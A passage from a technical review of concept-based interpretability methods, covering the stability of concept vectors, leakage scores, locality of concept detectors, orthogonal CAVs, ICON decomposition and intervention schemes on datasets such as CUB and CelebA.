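A low average similarity can also hide stable concepts. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) trained five sparse autoencoders on the same network's activations, changing only the seed, so all of the instability came from the extraction. Each learned 4,096 concepts, and the mean similarity between the resulting sets was 0.16. But the most important concepts, those with high "energy" in the paper's terms, matched almost perfectly across seeds. The CUB study reports only averages, and a breakdown by concept would show whether something similar happens there.

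**The training may be too short.** The CEMs trained on CUB for 25 epochs, while those in the study's intervention experiments trained for 100. Distances between concepts might settle only after the detectors become accurate. However, the dSprites CEMs reached a stability of 0.71 after training on about half as many images in total, although their data had only ten combinations of attributes and were much easier to learn. Raman and colleagues don't report how stability on CUB changes with training length.

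Even long training might not stabilise a CEM's neighbours, because its loss does not fully constrain them. It would help to refit the CAVs to one fixed network, and to test longer training and differences of means separately.

No published study appears to have applied the four criteria to newer concept-based models, but later papers treat the 2024 result as established. Hill and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the original study, call the failure to capture known relationships a major limitation of CEMs. *Digging Deeper* (2026), which extends their work to deeper hierarchies, says that most concept-based approaches treat concepts as flat and independent, and that this causes the failure. The 2024 study did not test most concept-based approaches, or whether this explanation is correct. Its evidence supports only the narrower claim that CEMs and classifier-based CAVs, trained and extracted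 in this particular way, had unstable neighbours on CUB.

### Concept vectors in language models

Results from large language models are very different. Scherbakov and colleagues made vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety and alignment, such as warmth and coldness. They used two language models to write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in five languages and ten genres. They then ran the stories through other models and calculated the vector for "warmth" as a model's average activation on warm stories minus its average on cold ones.

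Concepts with related meanings have similar vectors. In Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, "warmth vs coldness" had a cosine similarity of 0.943 with "empathy vs indifference" and 0.850 with "care vs harm". Its median cosine similarity with all the other concepts was 0.163.

To see whether other models arrange the concepts the same way, Scherbakov and colleagues listed each concept's cosine similarities with the other 1,035 concepts. They then compared the lists from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank everything in the same order. The median over concepts was 0.987, and 90% of concepts scored at least 0.967. Even "exact closed-form solution", one of the least reproducible concepts, scored 0.868.

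This is a test across models from different companies, which sounds harder than changing the seed of one model. It is also far more favourable in other ways:

- **Training.** The language models had learned from enormous amounts of text, compared with 4,796 photographs for the CUB models.
- **Extraction.** Vectors from two separate halves of the stories had a cosine of 0.994–0.995, so very little sampling noise remained.
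- **Examples.** Every model read the same stories, so anything that two concepts' stories have in common can affect all the models in the same way.
- **Score.** A correlation over 1,035 concepts mainly reflects the overall arrangement, while neighbour overlap counts only the three nearest concepts.

Two models with a Spearman correlation of 0.987 could still disagree about a concept's nearest neighbours. If the similarities in each list followed a normal distribution, that correlation would mean that the models typically differ by about 0.15 standard deviations on any one similarity. The third and fourth nearest of 1,035 concepts would be only about 0.11 standard deviations apart, so they would often swap places. Neighbour overlap would be far above its chance level of 0.003 but clearly below 1. Scherbakov and colleagues don't report neighbour overlap.

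A few broad contrasts also account for much of the agreement. One dimension, running roughly from good to bad, explains 23–25% of the variation among the vectors in each of the three models, and six dimensions explain 64% in Qwen. Models that matched only on these dimensions could have a fairly high correlation even if they differed on fine distinctions.

The shared stories are harder to rule out as an explanation for the agreement between models. Counts of words and word pairs alone distinguished the two sides with a median score of 0.986 on the same 0-to-1 ranking measure. For instance, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues replaced 60 distinctive words in the stories for ten pairs, and eight of the ten vectors kept a cosine of 0.94–0.98 with the original. This is good evidence that the vectors don't depend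 on a handful of words, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from the stories. One way to find out would be to build the same table of 1,036 concepts from the word counts and compare it with the models' tables.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) come closer to such a control in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They placed about 300 words one at a time in fixed sentences, such as "Thinking of the following concept:" followed by the word, so differences between concepts couldn't come from different stories. They compared 23 language models from six families, using a version of CKA that avoids the bias for long vectors by leaving out the diagonal entries. At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7, with a modest drop near the final layers.

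The models agreed with one another much more than with word2vec or GloVe, which derive word vectors from co-occurrences. Shuffling words among the sentence templates also reduced the agreement. So simple co-occurrence doesn't explain all of the agreement, though the models may have learned subtler statistics from much the same text.

This work also casts doubt on using a single vector per concept. Hu and colleagues changed the sentence to ask about different aspects of a word, such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes, and measured how the word's representation moved. Concepts moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7–15% of the variation. The movement was partly predictable, since the way words moved in a Qwen model helped predict how other words moved in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models. An average over contexts, like a CEM average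 over photographs, discards this information.

Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had patterns of movement more like that of Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest model tested (r = 0.78). Model size predicted this similarity less well (r = 0.31, not statistically significant). Better-trained networks may therefore learn more similar relationships between concepts, but the comparison included five smaller Qwen models, which share a design and training corpus with Qwen2.5-32B. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the same geometry appears in vision models, so their results can't show how longer training or more data would affect the neighbours of "grey wing".

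## When a captured relationship is a fault

Raman and colleagues count it as a success when the vectors for "grey wing" and "grey tail" are close together, because the vectors then reflect how the concepts are related. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, treat the same closeness as a defect. They call concepts entangled if their vectors point in similar directions, and they train the vectors to be at right angles so that each one represents only its own concept.

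Much of the conflict disappears if we ask how much information about other concepts is too much. If birds with grey wings usually have grey tails, then even perfectly accurate wing labels are informative about tails. A representation of wings is at fault when it carries more information about tails than those labels do, and a wing detector is at fault when it predicts wing colour from the tail.

### How a necktie detector comes to respond to men

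CelebA is a set of celebrity face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, such as "beard" and "necktie". These two often occur together because both are common in images of men. Training reinforces any cue that helps a detector match the labels, so a necktie detector can benefit from features typical of men, even features far from the collar.

Suppose that 20% of the men and 1% of the women in the training photographs wear neckties. In a new photograph the collar is blurred, and its pixels are four times as likely if the person is wearing a necktie as if they aren't. For a man, the odds of a necktie start at 0.25 and the collar raises them to 1, so the probability is 50%. For a woman, the odds rise from 0.01 to 0.04, so the probability is about 4%. On photographs like these, a detector that uses the person's sex will be more accurate than one that looks only at the collar.

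Now someone uses the detector at a school where half of the girls and half of the boys wear neckties. The same blurred collar should give an estimate of 80% for every pupil, but the detector still outputs 50% for a boy and 4% for a girl.

The output can mislead people even while the correlation lasts. Someone who reads "necktie: present" will assume that the model detected a necktie, when it may mostly have detected a man.

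### Leakage and the oracle impurity score

Leakage is information in a concept's representation beyond what the concept should carry. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) divides it into extra information about the label and extra information about other concepts. In the paper's example from cancer diagnosis, a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) is correlated with its stage (how far the cancer has spread). A model's score for grade can therefore contain information about stage, although doctors define the two independently.

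Joint training encourages leakage because the concept penalty still allows small variations in the concept outputs. Suppose a model outputs 0.90 for "black wing" on one photograph and 0.99 on another. Both count as "present", but the label predictor can use the difference to distinguish two species.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the oracle impurity score in 2023 to measure leakage between concepts. As Parisini and colleagues describe it, the calculation has three steps:

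1. For each pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true value of j from the model's representation of i. Record its AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random example with concept j above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5.
2. Do the same using the true label of i in place of the model's representation.
3. Subtract the second table of AUCs from the first and combine the differences:

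OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖.

Here π(ĉ, c) is the table from the model's representations, π(c, c) is the one from the true labels, and k is the number of concepts. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Take 100 birds, of which 50 have grey wings, 50 have grey tails and 40 have both. Knowing the true label for one concept predicts the other with an AUC of 0.80. Suppose the model's representation of "grey wing" predicts "grey tail" with an AUC of 0.95, its representation of "grey tail" predicts "grey wing" with 0.90, and each predicts its own concept perfectly. With k = 2, the score is

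(2/2) · √(0.15² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.18.

If both AUCs had been 0.80, the score would be zero, even though wings would still predict tails quite well. The score therefore does not penalize any relationship present in the labels.

A weakness of the squaring is that an AUC of 0.65 would add as much to the score as one of 0.95, so a model that has lost a true relationship can look as impure as one that exaggerates it. Parisini and colleagues also found that repeated evaluations of the same model gave very different scores, because each evaluation trains new networks.

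Their own scores use mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If I is mutual information, H is entropy (the uncertainty to begin with) and y is the label, the two scores are

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures the extra information that the model's concept scores carry about the task label, and interconcept leakage (ICL) measures the extra information that one concept's scores carry about another concept. In the example of 100 birds, the true labels for wings and tails share 0.28 on this scale. If the model's scores for them share 0.50, the ICL is the difference, 0.22. If the scores share 0.20, the ICL is zero, because a shortfall doesn't count as leakage.

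### What the leakage scores have found

Parisini and colleagues tested the scores on three artificial datasets with three to six concepts each, in versions with low and high correlation between concepts. They trained 60 or 70 CBMs on each version. To measure the harm from leakage, they gave each model's label predictor the true concepts and recorded how far its accuracy fell below that of a predictor trained on true concepts.

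This harm may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. On 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-drawn solids in coloured rooms, two CBMs predicted every concept and label correctly. When they were given the true concepts, one model's accuracy stayed the same, while the other's fell by 67 percentage points.

The table gives each score's correlation with this harm.

| Dataset | Correlation between concepts | CTL | ICL | OIS |
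|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Low | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | High | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | Low | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | High | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | Low | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | High | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL outperforms the oracle impurity score on all six datasets, but ICL does so on only three, despite the paper's claim that both do so on every dataset. The benchmark also favours CTL, because it measures lost label accuracy and CTL measures information about the label. For leakage between concepts, the older score's noise is therefore a stronger reason to replace it than these correlations are.

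The argument also rests on hard CBMs, which train the two stages separately and round each concept to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues say that these models have no leakage by construction. CTL and ICL were close to zero for them, but the oracle impurity score was not. But the argument holds only if the detectors are accurate. A hard detector that marks every man and no woman as wearing a necktie reveals a person's sex perfectly, even though it outputs only 0 or 1.

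Leakage increased when the concept penalty was weak and when a concept's representation could hold more information than a yes-or-no answer. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons, since the model could store the missing information in the remaining concepts. Using a linear label predictor for a non-linear task increased leakage in seven of nine. In one such case on 3dshapes, a CBM that could leak reached 99.8% accuracy and a hard CBM only 85.4%, so leakage can be very useful to a model judged on labels alone.

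CEMs leaked substantially at every setting that Parisini and colleagues tried. A concept's vectors clustered by the label and the other concepts as well as by whether the concept was present. Stronger concept supervision made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others. The researchers could not subtract the share due to the true labels here, because the length of the vectors biases estimates of mutual information. Instead they chose datasets in which the concepts were nearly unrelated, so almost any information a vector contained about another concept was excess. This is a reasonable substitute, although all the data were artificial.

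This finding is compatible with the result for the CEMs on CUB, whose neighbours were no more repeatable than chance, because a CEM can leak information about a relationship even when its basis doesn't reflect that relationship. For example, a vector for "grey wing" can vary from photograph to photograph in a way that reveals the tail colour, while its average over all photographs is far from the average for "grey tail".

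Raman and colleagues linked robustness to lower leakage, and they take this as a sign that their criteria capture something basic about representations. They measured leakage with the oracle impurity score and compared only the CEM's basis with the label basis. In the label basis, a concept's representation on each photograph is its true label, so the two tables of AUCs that the score compares should be the same and the impurity should be about zero. The result therefore mostly restates that the label basis is more robust than the CEM's on most datasets. Testing several kinds of trained model would show whether robustness and purity are correlated.

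### Detectors that look in the wrong place

Leakage scores compare a detector's output with the labels, so they can't show which part of the image produced that output. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tests whether detectors rely on the relevant part. It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that fully determines the concept. For "grey tail", this would be the pixels of the tail. A model respects locality if changes outside the region don't affect its prediction for the concept.

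They tried three kinds of change:

- An algorithm searches for the alteration outside the region that changes the prediction most.
- A mask covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept.
- A real image replaces the original. It has the same true value for the concept but may differ in every other way.

The artificial images had up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square, chosen independently. Every model identified the shapes perfectly, but the algorithm could still shift a concept's prediction by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

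These failures can't come from a learned relationship, because the shapes were unrelated. Neural networks are often vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes, and masking gives different results.

| Data | Model | Worst alteration elsewhere | Own region masked | Other region masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | CBM | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Artificial shapes | CEM | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
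| CUB | CBM | Not tested | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | Not tested | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | Not tested | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | Not tested | 0.024 | 0.020 |

COCO contains photographs of everyday scenes, and the concepts here are ten kinds of object. The numbers are average changes in a concept's predicted probability.

On the artificial shapes, the CBM was far more local than the CEM when measured by masking. Masking the wrong region barely changed the CBM's predictions, but it changed the CEM's nearly as much as masking the right region did. The locality study still recommends models such as CEMs, partly because the worst alteration affects them less.

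On CUB, neither model responded differently to the two masks. Covering a bird's tail had little effect on the prediction of its tail colour, even for predictions with at least 75% confidence. Raman and colleagues suggest that the models infer the tail from the body or head, perhaps because some photographs hide the tail. The labels give a further reason if, as is usual, they come from a majority vote within each species, because every bird of a species then has the same labelled tail colour. A model that recognises a crow by its beak can predict that colour without seeing the tail, and the prediction will always match the training label.

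More varied training data helped. In the test with real images, the average difference in prediction fell to 0.06 on the artificial shapes and 0.14 on CUB and COCO once the training set included half of the available concept combinations. This fits the necktie example, since sex is a less useful cue for a detector trained on images of women with neckties and men without them.

The study also derives a limit on how well a detector can do without looking at its own concept. Suppose that s known facts about other concepts each imply the missing concept's value with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each fact holds in at least a share β of images. A detector that uses only those facts then has an error of at most

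α + (1 − β)^s.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and s = 6, the limit is about 6.6%. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the facts were independent, but facts about correlated concepts usually aren't. For example, six copies of one fact help no more than one copy. The general point still holds, because strongly correlated concepts let a detector score well without using its own region.

On the two-shape images, oracle impurity scores stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 for models of every depth, but the models' sensitivity to changes elsewhere in the image varied widely. A low impurity score therefore does not guarantee that a detector responds to the right part of the image.

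### Separating entangled vectors

Entanglement causes trouble when someone uses a concept vector to change a network's activations. Erogullari and colleagues added the CAV for "necktie" to the internal representation of a face in an image generator. The new images had neckties, but some also gained moustaches and glasses. Entanglement also affected heatmaps, which marked the necktie region as evidence against "blond hair" because few people in CelebA have both.

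These CAVs are differences of means, which explains the overlap. Erogullari and colleagues reduce it by training all the CAVs together with an extra penalty:

L = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖².

L_CAV is the usual loss for fitting the vectors. Each row of C is one CAV, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between them. I is the identity matrix, and α sets the strength of the penalty. For two concepts with a cosine of 0.8, the penalty before weighting is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. It falls to zero when the vectors are at right angles. A variant puts more weight on chosen pairs.

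On CelebA, this made the vectors almost perfectly orthogonal, with only a small average loss in how well they separated images with and without each concept. "Pale skin" improved most and "young" worsened most. When the penalty was too strong, the vectors no longer corresponded to their concepts.

A controlled test shows the benefit of orthogonal CAVs. The researchers stamped a date on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn the stamp as a shortcut for "blond". They also added a white box to 50% of the stamped images and 10% of the unstamped ones, which made the box and the stamp correlated. They then tried to remove the shortcut by subtracting activations along the CAV for the stamp. With the original CAV, accuracy rose slightly on stamped images but dropped considerably on clean ones, because the subtraction also removed related information.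 With the orthogonal CAV, accuracy was good on both.

Orthogonal vectors can still mix concepts. If "necktie" is really (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), then (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are orthogonal, but each contains both concepts. The method relies on L_CAV to keep the vectors close to their concepts, and it can only separate concepts that someone has labelled. It also changes the analyst's vectors, not the network, so a detector that relies on a person's sex will still do so.

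Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, separates concepts during training instead. It transforms a layer's activations so that they are uncorrelated, and gives each concept its own axis. But when concepts are correlated, as grey wings and grey tails may be in the photographs, uncorrelated axes can't all match their concepts exactly.

Orthogonal vectors are clearly useful for removing a date stamp, though not for studying relationships.

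### Auditing a network that has correlated concepts

Entangled vectors also produce false alarms when someone checks a network for shortcuts. The usual check is whether a classifier can detect each concept in the network's activations. If a network relies on sex, income may be detectable too, only because the two are correlated in the data used for the check. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that orthogonal CAVs treat only a symptom of this problem, and that the analyst should consider all the concepts at once.

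ICON divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts. Treating the label as another concept, it first finds the weighted combinations of concepts that vary most closely with combinations of the activations. It then divides the variation that each combination explains among its concepts, starting with the most heavily weighted. It assigns each later concept only the variation that the earlier ones left unexplained, and reports whatever none of them explains as a separate share.

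The researchers tested this on simulated images with 100 candidate concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the network. As they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear classifier assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while ICON's estimate grew by a factor of at most 1.2. In the layer before the output, ICON's total error was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the output, an ordinary regression measure was slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.15.

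In a second test, a skin-cancer network was trained on images without a certain microscope artefact, so it could not have learned to use it. Rane and colleagues audited the network with images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while the linear classifier gave it up to 12%. In networks trained to use the artefact, ICON gave it up to 43%.

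ICON avoids false alarms partly through its rule for shared variation, which is a convention. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, and a network's output is the first plus 0.9 times the second. The network uses them almost equally, but ICON would attribute about 91% of the output's variation to the first and 9% to the second, because it assigns all their shared variation to the first. This rule is sensible when screening for the concept most responsible for a problem, but it would hide a relationship that the network uses. ICON also assumes that activations encode concepts linearly.

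A network that looked for signs of binge drinking in brain scans was right 60.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the sample. The best evidence for this finding is that accuracy fell to 53.3% when Rane and colleagues retrained the network on a subsample without that correlation. Some of the drop may be due to having fewer scans, but it is what one would expect if most of the apparent signal came from sex.

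### A stricter bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. A CBM's loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept but does not limit what else the unit contains. In principle, one unit could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the requirement.

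This also undermines interventions. Changing the unit for "black wing" changes everything the unit encodes, and the concept's value alone doesn't determine what the unit's new value should be. The usual workaround is to set the unit to its 5th or 95th percentile.

The minimal CBM adds a third term to the loss, which penalises variation in a unit's value that its concept label doesn't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the term reduces to the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, 3 for present and −3 for absent. Suppose two photographs with black wings give values of 2 and 4. An ordinary CBM converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, and its loss does little to bring them closer. The new term pulls both towards 3, so the label predictor can get little information about the tail from the difference between them. Training also adds random noise to each unit, which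 hides small differences that remain. During an intervention, a person who marks the wing as black sets the unit to 3, which now clearly means that the concept is present.

The term lets the model keep the part of a relationship that the labels support. If grey wings and grey tails usually occur together in the labels, their units will usually both be near 3. Orthogonal vectors and whitening don't allow for this.

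It also has two inherent limits. If the listed concepts are not enough to determine the label, a model that can't leak will lose accuracy. The term also measures only whether a unit's value matches its label, not how the model arrived at that value. If every man in the training photographs wore a necktie and no woman did, a detector for "man" could produce exactly 3 and −3 in the right places by detecting neckties. The minimal CBM would then be free of leakage but would still have learned the wrong relationship between neckties and men.

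### Digits and colours

The same ambiguity affects an experiment that Raman and colleagues use to argue for learning relationships between concepts. They trained CEMs on versions of coloured MNIST in which the digit and colour matched in 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images, with random colours in the rest. As the share of matches rose, the CEMs predicted both concepts and labels more accurately, and interventions helped more. The researchers conclude that models can use these relationships to improve their performance.

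That is true of the data they used, but a shortcut would give the same result. Suppose 10% of the digits are illegible. Model A reads the digit if it can and uses the colour only for the illegible ones. Model B always uses the colour. If every digit has its own colour, both models identify all the digits correctly. If the colours were shuffled, model A would still be right about 91% of the time, because it reads 90% of the digits and gets a tenth of the others right by chance. Model B would be right 10% of the time.

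Leakage scores could not tell the models apart either. When digits and colours match perfectly, the true colour label predicts the digit with an AUC of 1, so no representation can exceed it. Distinguishing the models would require training on matched colours and testing on shuffled ones, and Raman and colleagues report no such test. A set with fully matched colours also has only ten combinations to learn instead of a hundred, which could raise accuracy by itself.

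### A test in two parts

A usable test therefore needs to check both whether a concept's representation contains more information about another concept than the true labels warrant, and whether the predictions remain accurate when the two concepts are no longer correlated.

| | Predictions hold up | Predictions fail |
|---|---|---|
| **No excess information** | A warranted relationship | A shortcut that the labels cannot reveal |
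| **Excess information** | Leakage that these predictions don't depend on | Leakage or a shortcut that they do depend on |

To answer the first question, an analyst can compute the oracle impurity score or ICL on images the model didn't train on. Checking each pair of concepts helps, because an average over all the pairs in CUB could hide a serious fault in one. The analyst can estimate what the score would be without leakage by computing it for a hard CBM with accurate detectors.

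To test whether a detector relies on two concepts usually appearing together, the analyst needs a balanced set, with equal numbers of images containing both concepts, neither, and each one alone. Suppose a necktie detector is right on 99% of the images that fit the usual pattern (both concepts or neither) and 40% of those that break it (only one). Its accuracy is 96% on a test set where 95% of the images fit the pattern, but 69.5% on a balanced set.

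A drop is not always a fault. Model A loses 9 points when the colours are shuffled because it makes sensible guesses about digits it can't read. It is fairer to compare a model with a detector that sees only the concept's own region. A model that scores well below that detector is a concern. In the shuffled test, the detector would score about as well as model A and far better than model B.

Testing an existing model on balanced data shows whether that model depends on the correlation. Retraining it, as Rane and colleagues did with the brain scans, shows whether the data contain another signal that a model could use.

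The second part of the test is difficult on CUB because the majority vote gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, which leaves no exceptions within a species. An analyst could hold out whole species with unusual combinations, but if few species have grey wings without grey tails, editing the photographs may be the only way to get enough test cases.

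## Using relationships to correct concept predictions

Correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, so a person who has confirmed that a bird has grey wings still has to check its tail separately, even though the wings are good evidence about the tail.

In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) needed an average of 13 corrections per CUB photograph to raise a CBM's accuracy from about 68% to 90%. People may not have the patience to make that many. Participants in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) made only two or three on average. One way to save effort is to choose carefully which concepts to correct. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a selection rule that halves the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 for random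 choices. Another way is to let each correction update related concepts.

Correcting only one concept can also create an unfamiliar combination of concepts. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a grey bird's wings, back and tail are brown. Correcting only the wings gives the label predictor a bird with grey wings but a brown back and tail, which may not match any species. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, warn that such combinations can make the label prediction worse.

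### Basis-aided intervention

Raman and colleagues use the distances in a concept basis to fill in the concepts that nobody has checked. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. A person supplies the true values, 1 or 0, of r of the k concepts.
2. For each remaining concept j, the algorithm finds the q corrected concepts whose vectors are nearest to j's vector. Call this set I(j).
3. It averages their true values: ĉ_j = (1/|I(j)|) · Σ c_j′, summed over the concepts j′ in I(j).
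4. The label predictor runs on the r true values and the k − r averages.

Their illustration uses a bird's wing, body, head and tail, with q = 2. Suppose a person confirms that the wing and body are grey but the head is not. In the basis, "grey tail" is 0.3 from "grey wing", 0.5 from "grey body" and 1.2 from "grey head" (the numbers are invented). Only the two nearest, wing and body, affect the value for "grey tail", which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If the body were not grey, the value would be 0.5, and a CEM would mix the "present" and "absent" versions of "grey tail" equally.

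This procedure ignores the image. Even if the detector assigns a 99% probability to a white tail, the average replaces that prediction. This is a serious weakness when few concepts have been corrected. If "grey wing" is the only corrected concept and its value is 1, it is the nearest corrected concept to all 111 others, so they all become 1 too. Correcting a whole group at a time avoids this extreme case, because most concepts in a group are absent, but the nearest corrected concept may still have little to do with the one being filled in.

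An appendix to the paper describes a gentler version that keeps some of the detector's prediction. It relies on the neighbours when they are similar to concept j and on the detector when they are not. That description corresponds to

w_j · ĉ_j + (1 − w_j) · g(x)_j,

where g(x)_j is the detector's output and w_j is the average cosine similarity between concept j and its chosen neighbours. The printed formula is different: (1 − w_j) · ĉ_j + g(x)_j. It gives the neighbours less weight the more similar they are, and its result can be greater than 1. For example, let the neighbours' average be 1 and the detector's output 0.3:

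| Similarity w_j | Formula as described | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.2 |

### What averaging cannot infer

Averaging the values of a concept's neighbours provides no way to infer that the concept is absent because a neighbour is present. Raman and colleagues suggest that their approach can determine "black body" from "white body", which would require this inference. Suppose a person confirms that the body is white. If "white body" is among the nearest neighbours of "black body", the average moves "black body" towards present, which is wrong. If it isn't, the confirmation has no effect on "black body".

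The experiments avoid this problem within a group by correcting whole groups at once. The problem remains between groups. For example, white underparts should count against a black belly, but CUB puts those two concepts in different groups.

The weighted formula could in principle infer that a concept is absent when the similarity is negative. But cosines in the label basis are never negative, because its vectors contain only ones and zeros. In other bases, the algorithm would seldom pick a corrected concept with a negative similarity, because it picks the most similar ones.

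A table of one-way probabilities can easily represent one concept ruling out another. If P(black belly | white underparts) is close to 0, confirming white underparts makes a black belly very unlikely. The paper's two theorems are about such a table, although the algorithm doesn't use it.

### The two theorems

The first theorem gives the number of images that the label vectors need to estimate the whole table well. The published bound has the wrong sign on its logarithm. As printed, it is a negative number, so a single image would be enough. The corrected version is

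n > (3/(ε²θ)) · ln(1/(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/k²))).

Here ε is the largest error we will accept, δ is the probability of exceeding it, and θ is the smallest probability in the true table. For CUB's 112 concepts, with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and θ = 0.05, the bound is 6,000 × 12.4, or about 74,000 images. Raman and colleagues trained their models on 4,796 images.

The bound also fails if any two concepts never occur together, because θ is then 0 and no number of images is enough. CUB's concepts come in mutually exclusive groups, so the theorem gives no guarantee for CUB, even though the method works best on that dataset.

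This is a problem with the proof, not with estimating co-occurrence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives a bound that doesn't involve θ. For the same ε and δ, it requires about 660 images of each concept, or about 13,000 in total if the rarest concept appears in 5% of them. With 4,796 images, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.17 for the rarest concepts, and the typical error should be much smaller. If the annotations come from a majority vote within each species, a few photographs of each species are enough to work out the whole table.

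The second theorem bounds the accuracy we expect to lose when the table contains errors. It assumes that we predict each unknown concept from the one corrected concept with the highest entry in the table. Errors can make us choose the wrong one, so the bound multiplies the probability of each wrong choice by the accuracy we would lose, then adds up the results. (The printed version has the sign of the loss reversed.) We are likely to confuse two concepts only when their entries are close, and then we lose little accuracy. For example, suppose the best entry is 0.9, the next is 0.7, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The theorem gives a probability of about 2.3% for confusing them, so the expected loss is 0.023 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005.

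This reasoning doesn't apply to the algorithm, which averages q neighbours instead of choosing one. More seriously, the theorem uses the probability of the corrected concept given the unknown one, when it should use the probability of the unknown concept given the corrected one. In the earlier food example, every image with onions also shows vegetables. By the theorem, "vegetables" would therefore be a perfect predictor of "onions", although only a quarter of the images with vegetables have onions. So the case for basis-aided intervention depends on the experiments.

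### Results with good and poor bases

The main test used CEMs trained on CUB for 100 epochs. Raman and colleagues corrected between 0 and 28 randomly chosen concept groups, in steps of four, and averaged the results over three seeds.

The label basis improved accuracy when between 20% and 80% of the groups were known. Below that range there was too little information to spread, and above it there was little left to correct. The CAV and CEM bases reduced accuracy by up to 10% compared with ordinary corrections. This isn't surprising, because a concept's neighbours in those bases were about as repeatable as random ones, so fairly good predictions were replaced with guesses copied from unrelated concepts.

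Models with less training benefited more. A CEM trained for 50 epochs with the label basis was more accurate than one trained for 100 epochs without it. The researchers conclude that more training can't replicate the gain, but they didn't train any model for more than 100 epochs.

Fully trained models were already perfect on the simpler datasets, so the models had to be weakened to show an effect. With only a tenth of the data, and a single epoch of training on dSprites, the label basis generally helped, though on dSprites it did so only when more than 20% of the concepts were known. On CheXpert, corrections made little difference to accuracy.

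These results show that co-occurrence in the annotations is useful for spreading corrections. The label basis doesn't come from a model, so the results don't show whether a model would respond better to corrections if it learned the same relationships itself. Testing this would require a model whose own basis has stable, correct neighbours, and neither the CAVs nor the CEMs provided such a basis on CUB.

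The results also don't show that we need a basis. CUB has at most 200 distinct concept patterns, so after a person answers questions about a dozen groups, only a few species may still fit. Looking up those species directly might work as well as filling in the missing concepts.

### Learning the update from annotations

Singhi and colleagues replace the averaging rule with a small neural network, which they call a concept realignment model. It takes the concept values a person has corrected, along with the detectors' predictions for the remaining concepts, and outputs a new list that leaves the person's values unchanged. The label predictor then uses this new list.

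Training simulates a person who corrects one concept after another, and penalises the network whenever its output differs from the true annotations. The original model can stay frozen. Because the network can learn any pattern in the annotations, it can infer "not black" from "white". It also uses the detectors' predictions, which carry information from the image.

The table shows how many corrections a CBM needed to reach several targets. AwA2 is a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal, annotated with 85 concepts. Concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from the true ones.

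| Target | Without realignment | With realignment |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, 93.9% label accuracy | About 24 | About 16 |
| CUB, concept loss down to a tenth | 23 | 11 |
| AwA2, 98% label accuracy | 19 | 12 |
| AwA2, concept loss down to a tenth | More than 60 | About 16 |

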